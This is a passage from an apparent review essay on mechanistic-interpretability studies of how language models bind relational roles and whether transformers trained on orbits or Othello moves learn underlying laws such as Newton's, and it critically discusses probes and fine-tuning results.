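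Yang and colleagues traced the model's answer to three groups of attention heads, units that draw information from earlier words. Heads in the early layers compare the words in each example and mark the last one as an A or a B, depending on which earlier word it matches. Heads in the middle layers use these marks to predict whether an A or a B should come next. Heads in the late layers then find the word that has the predicted role in the unfinished example.

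To test the marks, the researchers made pairs of prompts in which the examples ended with the same words, but those words served as A's in one prompt and B's in the other. Transferring the activations for these words from one prompt to the other pushed the model towards the answer for the other pattern. The words were the same in both prompts, so the activations must have carried their roles.

Disabling the most important heads in any of the three groups quickly brought the probability of the right answer to zero. To do as much damage with the least important heads in the same layers, the researchers had to disable almost all of them. Each of these tests used only 20 prompts. The marks also kept some information about the particular word, so they weren't completely abstract.

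### Why the accounts differ

In all three studies, models partly separated what something is from the role it has, and changing the role changed the answer. The three steps that Yang and colleagues found resemble those in the family experiments, where the model goes from a name to a role, works with roles, and returns to a name.

Qin and colleagues describe a role as a place in a network of links, Dai and colleagues as a pair of numbers, and Yang and colleagues as a letter in a pattern. These descriptions closely match the tasks, since a family of three generations already forms a chain and a text with several facts about each person already forms a grid. Both the family and the grid experiments used Qwen3-8B, so differences between models are unlikely to fully explain why the accounts differ.

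The chain and the grid may depend on the same kind of role. Beth and Eve were each the second person introduced in their text, so Eve could have taken over the role of "second person mentioned", as long as the model also stored how the first, second and third people were linked. The tests of position don't rule this out, because they never changed the order in which the text introduced people.

Researchers could separate family role from order of mention by reversing the sentences, so that the text begins "Beth has daughter Carol". Beth would then be mentioned first, but her place in the family would be the same. If Eve's activation from a text in the usual order could still take over Beth's role, that role would have to be more than order of mention.

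Networks trained differently can do nearly the same task in partly different ways. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained fairly small networks from scratch on the ABA and ABB patterns. These networks learned to mark roles the way Llama3-70B does, but used a different method to apply them to the unfinished example.

Li and Webb then studied when networks learn to use roles. They swapped the state for one role with the state for the other and counted how often the network gave the answer for the opposite pattern. Networks trained on 200 different examples almost never did, while those trained on 100,000 did every time.

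Their most useful result came from networks that answered correctly without using roles in this way. In some training sets, half of the words appeared only as A's and the other half only as B's. The networks still did almost perfectly on new examples of this kind, but swapping the internal states for the two roles hardly ever changed their answers. When networks were trained with any word in either role, the swap changed their answers 98% of the time. The networks trained with fixed roles could apparently rely on the words themselves. Those with a vocabulary of only 100 words failed when the researchers gave each word the opposite role. Those with larger vocabularies still succeeded, so a network whose answers don't change after the swap may have some other way to apply the rule.

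A plain network without attention also learned to use roles, though it needed about twice as much training. Varied examples mattered more than a design suited to comparing things. These networks learned to separate a role from whatever fills it without anyone building that separation in, which is further evidence against Cudworth's inference from comparing to innate ideas.

### New names, correct roles and actual use

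In the family experiments, even a difference measured with Daisy's name worked for Alice and Carol, so the results carried over to new people. But the relations were always familiar. A harder test would define an invented relation in the prompt and ask the model to draw conclusions from it.

The models also generally got the roles right. They distinguished mothers from daughters and changed their answers when two people swapped places. They did worse when the text left a relation open. Part of understanding "taller" is knowing when two comparisons don't settle a third. For example, if Alice is taller than Beth and Beth is shorter than Carol, we can't tell whether Alice is taller than Carol. The instructions said to answer "Unknown" in such cases, but the models didn't do so reliably.

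Changing the models' internal states changed their answers much as the hypothesis predicts. This is good evidence that the models use states that represent roles, and it is stronger than the other evidence.

This is less direct evidence that the model has a state for the relation itself. Qin and colleagues moved people between roles, but they didn't replace only the state for "has daughter" with the state for "has mother". If that replacement made the model treat Beth as Alice's mother, we would have much better reason to think that it has a reusable state for each relation. The closest result is the shift from one relation to the next in the grid, though a relation's position in the grid partly reflects the order in which the text introduces it.

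The experiments reveal very little about whether models understand causes and nothing about whether they understand purposes. In the gene setting, a prompt might say that one gene activates a second, which represses a third, and ask whether the first represses the third. A model can answer by multiplying a plus by a minus to get a minus, without knowing that removing the second gene would stop the first from affecting the third by that route. Asking about the removal would be a better test of causal understanding. The gene results are also less informative because Gemma-3-27B couldn't reliably answer some of the original questions.

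The prompts are also much tidier than ordinary writing. Qin and colleagues used two short sentences in a fixed form, chose single-token names, and added spaces so that the words always lined up. Dai and colleagues had a language model write more natural versions of their texts, but in a collection of real documents, they could find the grid only in those that resembled the examples used to fit their method. In a novel, the same woman may be "Anna", "the doctor" and "his aunt", and she may become a mother halfway through. None of these experiments tested whether a model keeps a single role for a character described in several ways, or changes that role when the character's relationships change.

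## Models that predict orbits without the law behind them

A sentence such as "Alice has daughter Beth" states a relation, but a list of a planet's positions doesn't state how the planet's motion depends on its star. A model trained on such lists would have to work that out. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus, which let him predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that depends on mass and distance. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that could predict orbits had also learned Newton's force law.

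### From positions to forces

The researchers simulated ten million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded each body's position at regular intervals. A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next positions from these records, which totaled 20 billion tokens. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in positions (R² > 0.9999). A planet hardly moves in one step, so a baseline that predicts no movement is also fairly accurate. But at one step ahead, the transformer's average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the baseline's, and at 100 steps ahead it was about 1,000 times smaller.

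Newton's law gives the force between a planet of mass m₁ and a star of mass m₂ at a distance r, where G is a constant:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Vafa and colleagues trained the transformer further to predict the force on a planet instead of its next position. For our solar system, they gave it the true force at 1% of the points, and it predicted the force at the rest poorly.

They then fine-tuned it on the size of the force in 9,000 simulated systems and had a program search for a formula that fitted its answers about other systems. They repeated the search on five samples and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was

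F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

which makes the force depend on the planet's mass but not on the star's mass or the distance. For comparison, the researchers wrote a simple program that received the true masses, positions and velocities, and based each answer on the two most similar cases it had seen. The same search recovered Newton's law from that program's answers in all five samples.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But the samples, which they call galaxies, are random draws from a single test set, and all the outputs came from one fine-tuned model. If the model followed any simple law, similar samples should have produced similar formulas. Three of the five formulas leave out distance, so it seems more likely that no short formula fits the model's outputs well.

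The comparison with the simple program is also uneven, because that program received each planet's mass. A light planet and a heavy one that start in the same place at the same velocity follow almost the same orbit, so a planet's mass can hardly be inferred from a record of its positions. Because the force depends on mass, the transformer could get the force wrong even if it had learned how force depends on distance. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) similarly argues that when a model generates a physically wrong video, the cause may be a wrong state rather than a missing law. Five of the six models tested reproduced all the laws in question when given two seconds of earlier motion.

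Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem in two ways. They gave the transformer the force at two points on each test orbit, so that it only had to work out how the force changed along the orbit. They also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, in which each body visibly moves the other. The search then produced F ∝ m₁/eʳ. In this formula, the force falls with distance, but at the wrong rate, and it doesn't depend on the second mass. Missing information about masses therefore can't explain the whole failure.

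### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one of many things someone could ask about an orbit. According to MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, a system that had learned something about the world would need to be able to adapt to any possible task. Vafa and colleagues' inductive bias probe tries to test this. The researchers fine-tune a model on many small, made-up tasks and examine how it generalizes beyond the examples in each one. Many rules fit a small set of examples, so the rule the model adopts reveals its inductive bias.

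The simplest version uses tasks with two possible answers. Suppose a walker starts on square 1 of a line of five squares, and each move is a step right, a step left or a pause. Each task randomly labels every square 0 or 1. The model receives some lists of moves, each with the label of the square where the walker ends up, and then has to predict that label for other lists.

The probe has two measures. A model respects state if it gives the same label to lists that end on the same square. It distinguishes state if it gives the same label to lists that end on different squares no more often than chance. The table shows how three imaginary models might label four lists in four tasks.

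| Moves | Final square | Goes by the square | Labels all lists alike | Goes by the last move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Right, pause | 2 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| Right, right | 3 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Right, right, pause | 3 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| **Same label when the square is the same** | | 100% | 100% | 50% |
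| **Same label when the square is different** | | 50% | 100% | 75% |

The model that labels lists by their square is ideal. Because the labels are random, it gives two different squares the same label half the time. The model that gives every list the same label does just as well on the first measure, so the probe needs the second. Vafa and colleagues rescale both measures so that a perfect model scores 1.

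Orbits don't fall into a few separate states, so the researchers measured whether the transformer gave similar answers for orbits with similar masses, positions and velocities. Over 100 tasks, it often gave similar answers for very different orbits and different answers for very similar ones. It also did poorly on the pairs of bodies with similar masses.

### Squares on a line and on a board

Vafa and colleagues also trained five kinds of network on the walker's moves. All five always predicted a legal next move. They did well on the probe when the line was very short, but their scores fell as it got longer. With five squares, the transformer scored 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it, the lowest of the five on both. An LSTM, an older design that reads one item at a time and updates a running memory, did best, scoring 0.78 and 0.92. That design suits a task in which each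 move changes the walker's position by at most one square.

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A transformer trained only on lists of moves predicts a legal next move more than 99% of the time. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises earlier evidence that such a model tracks the board. Linear probes can read the position from its activations, and changing the activations along the probes' directions changes its predicted moves. However, Vafa and colleagues' Othello transformer scored, on their own probe, only 0.70 for respecting state and 0.62 for distinguishing between states.

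The researchers suggest that the models merge states that allow the same next moves. On squares 2, 3 and 4 of the line, for example, the walker can step left, step right or pause, so a model doesn't need to distinguish these squares to predict a legal move. In Othello, the transformer's score for distinguishing boards was 0.46 when they allowed the same next moves and 0.63 when they didn't. All five kinds of network had this kind of gap in both games. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to reproduce the whole board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board that allowed the same legal moves as the true one.

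Merging is limited because a disc that doesn't affect the next move may affect a later one. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, separated the ways training teaches an Othello model about the board. The penalty for a wrong next move taught the model about squares that affect that move, but had no detectable effect on what it learned about the others. It learned something about those because later predictions can draw on its earlier activations and because it uses the same parameters at every point in the game. Probes could therefore read those squares better than chance, though less well than the squares that affect the next move.

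It's unclear how much the low Othello scores matter. Vafa and colleagues also trained the networks to answer three new questions about the board, such as which player has more discs. On that question, a transformer that had already learned to predict moves got 95.6% right, compared with 75.4% for one trained from scratch. The first transformer had evidently learned something useful about the board from predicting moves. Yet the one trained from scratch did better on the probe, scoring 0.71 and 0.84.

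Vafa and colleagues say that models with better probe scores did better on the new questions, but they report the correlations without their signs. Correlations recalculated from the published scores have the same sizes, but those with accuracy are negative, which means that models with better probe scores tended to do worse on the new questions. A low probe score is therefore weak evidence that an Othello model can't use what it has learned about the board.

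### Long and short contexts

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that Vafa and colleagues' orbit model failed partly because of how positions were encoded. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each a little over two million kilometres wide, and given every bin its own token. Each token started with a random vector, so neighbouring bins were initially no more related than distant ones. The model had to learn from the orbits which bins were close together.

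The published model's token vectors encode the planets' coordinates only roughly. When Liu and colleagues used a linear probe to recover the coordinates from these vectors, R² was about 0.86. They argue that a model can't work out a force that depends on distance without an accurate map. But they probed only the model's input vectors, and its later layers may locate the planets more precisely. Its excellent predictions would be hard to explain otherwise.

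To find out what a good map requires, they trained small transformers on points along a wave. With V bins and D training tokens, the error in the map was roughly

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

Doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally accurate. Fewer bins make the map easier to learn but the positions less precise.

Another solution is to give the model the coordinates themselves. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found it worked less well. Liu and colleagues found that small errors built up as the model fed its predictions back into itself, until the planet fell into the sun or flew away. They added random noise to the positions during training to teach the model to cope with such errors. With the right amount of noise, coordinates gave better predictions than bins, whatever the amount of training data.

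The model still didn't represent force accurately until the researchers shortened its context, the number of past positions it could use. The table shows how well linear probes could recover the shape of the ellipse and the force from the model's activations.

| Past positions available | R² for the ellipse | R² for the force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

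Newton's laws explain why two positions are enough. If the time between positions is short,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

Suppose a planet moves from position 10 to 12 along one axis. Without any force, it would reach 14 next, but the star's pull might slow it so that it reaches only 13.9. A model given only two positions has to compute this correction at every step, but a model given 100 can fit an ellipse to them and continue along it.

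The model with 100 positions made better predictions. Liu and colleagues explain that an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force worked out from two. Training for accurate prediction alone would therefore favour the ellipse. To get a model that represented force accurately, the researchers had to restrict its input, and they chose two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's laws. This supports Cudworth to the extent that the data weren't enough by themselves. But the researchers added a limit on memory, which is much less than an idea of cause.

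### What the replies leave untested

Liu and colleagues don't run the original test. They don't fine-tune their models to predict forces or use the inductive bias probe, so they don't show that a model with a short context would do better at a new task. Their linear probes may also pick up information that the model doesn't use. By the equation above, acceleration is roughly a weighted sum of three positions, so a linear probe might recover it from activations that represent only positions.

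Their orbits were also simpler, with only one planet each and a star whose mass was always the same. The model with two positions could therefore learn how the force varies with distance but not how it varies with the star's mass, so calling the model Newtonian somewhat overstates what it could learn.

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) reply more directly in *The Observer Effect in World Models*. They repeated the orbit experiment with a transformer of the same size and tried to recover the force without changing the model. On orbits outside the training range, a linear probe's predictions correlated at 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.45 for a probe that used only the raw positions. After they fine-tuned the whole model to predict force, the correlation was 0.05.

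Internò and colleagues argue that fine-tuning destroyed the knowledge it was supposed to measure. Information about the planet's speed and distance became harder to find in the neurons that had changed most, while information about mass remained. They attribute this loss to fine-tuning data in which every star had the same mass. That explanation fits the test on our own solar system, but Vafa and colleagues say their larger set of simulated systems included stars from half to five times the sun's mass.

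The formula Internò and colleagues recovered from the unchanged model also only partly matched Newton's law. It added 1/r² to a complicated expression involving distance and the star's mass, whereas Newton's law multiplies 1/r² by the masses.

Fine-tuning can also make a model look better than it is. Internò and colleagues tested several networks that had failed to learn how a simulated supernova develops. Linear probes for the supernova's energy reached correlations of about 0.2 at best. Full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71, probably because the network learned to predict the energy during the test itself.

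Both sides could be right about the orbit model. It may represent a good deal about force, and ordinary fine-tuning may still fail to build on this. That would be a real limitation, since a person who understood orbits wouldn't forget about distance while learning to calculate forces. But fitting a linear readout to an unchanged model is another way to adapt it to a new task. If the readout worked with as few examples as Vafa and colleagues gave their model, that would be much stronger evidence that the model could use what it had learned. Running the original test on Liu and colleagues' model with two positions would also help, but none of these papers does this.

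### Ellipses as relations

Liu and colleagues describe the model that fits ellipses as a mere curve-fitter that effectively memorises its training data. This seems too harsh. An ellipse relates all of a planet's positions to one another and to the star, and the model could apply this relation to orbits it had never seen. By the working definition, the model has some grasp of a geometric relation if it uses the states that the probes found, but Liu and colleagues didn't change those states to check whether it does.

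The model may still not represent what the planet's motion depends on, which Grimm and Dellsén would require for understanding. If a passing comet nudged the planet onto a new orbit, a model that relies on 100 past positions would at first be using mostly positions from the old ellipse, while one that works out the force would need only two new positions. Liu and colleagues speculate that a model that had learned the force law would do better in radically new situations, but they don't test this.

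A second star would be a harder test. The planet's path would generally no longer be an ellipse, but someone who understood the force could still predict it by adding the pulls of the two stars. The model with two positions might also fail here, because it was trained only on systems with one star. It could have learned how a planet accelerates at each distance without learning that the star causes the acceleration.

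### From orbits to language models

The orbit models were trained only on positions, whereas large language models are trained on text that states Newton's law many times. The orbit models' failures are therefore weak evidence about whether a language model understands gravity. But they do show that a model can predict almost perfectly and still not use the law when it learns a new task, so good predictions alone wouldn't show that a language model uses the law.

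Vafa and colleagues ran a small test on three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet in each of five solar systems, along with the size of the force at ten of those positions. The prompt said the planet was orbiting a sun, but called the forces "outcomes" without explaining what they were. The models had to predict the forces at the other positions, and most of their answers were poor. The formulas that best fitted these answers were simpler than those for the orbit transformer, though the researchers suspect this is because the test used fewer solar systems.

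In the example prompt, the outcome is about 0.00002908 when the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01). The squared distance from the sun is 26.06² + 7.01², or about 728, and multiplying this by the outcome gives 0.0212. Another known point gives the same result, as Newton's law predicts. These two points are too close together to rule out other laws, but the remaining eight would help. Someone who recognised the pattern could find every missing outcome by dividing 0.0212 by the squared distance.

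A model could fail because it doesn't recognise the outcomes as forces, or because it makes mistakes in hundreds of calculations. In either case, it could still have learned Newton's law and be able to use it when someone asks about gravity. Newer models may do much better, given how well GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games.

The merging of Othello boards also may not carry over fully to language models. Rofin and colleagues trained small language models on children's stories and found that the models predicted words much less well if later words couldn't influence what they learned to represent earlier in the text. The researchers also disabled individual features in Gemma 2, a larger language model, and found that some mattered far more for later words than for the next one. These features often related to code or the formal structure of a text. A language model can therefore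 learn distinctions that make no difference to the next word, though these findings don't show whether those distinctions include the ones that matter for understanding causes.

Researchers could repeat the orbit test on current language models, telling some that the outcomes are forces and letting some use a calculator. They could also replace Newton's law with an invented one, such as a force that falls with the cube of the distance. Recalling the familiar formula would then give the wrong answers, but a model could still find the right ones by working out the relation from the ten known points.
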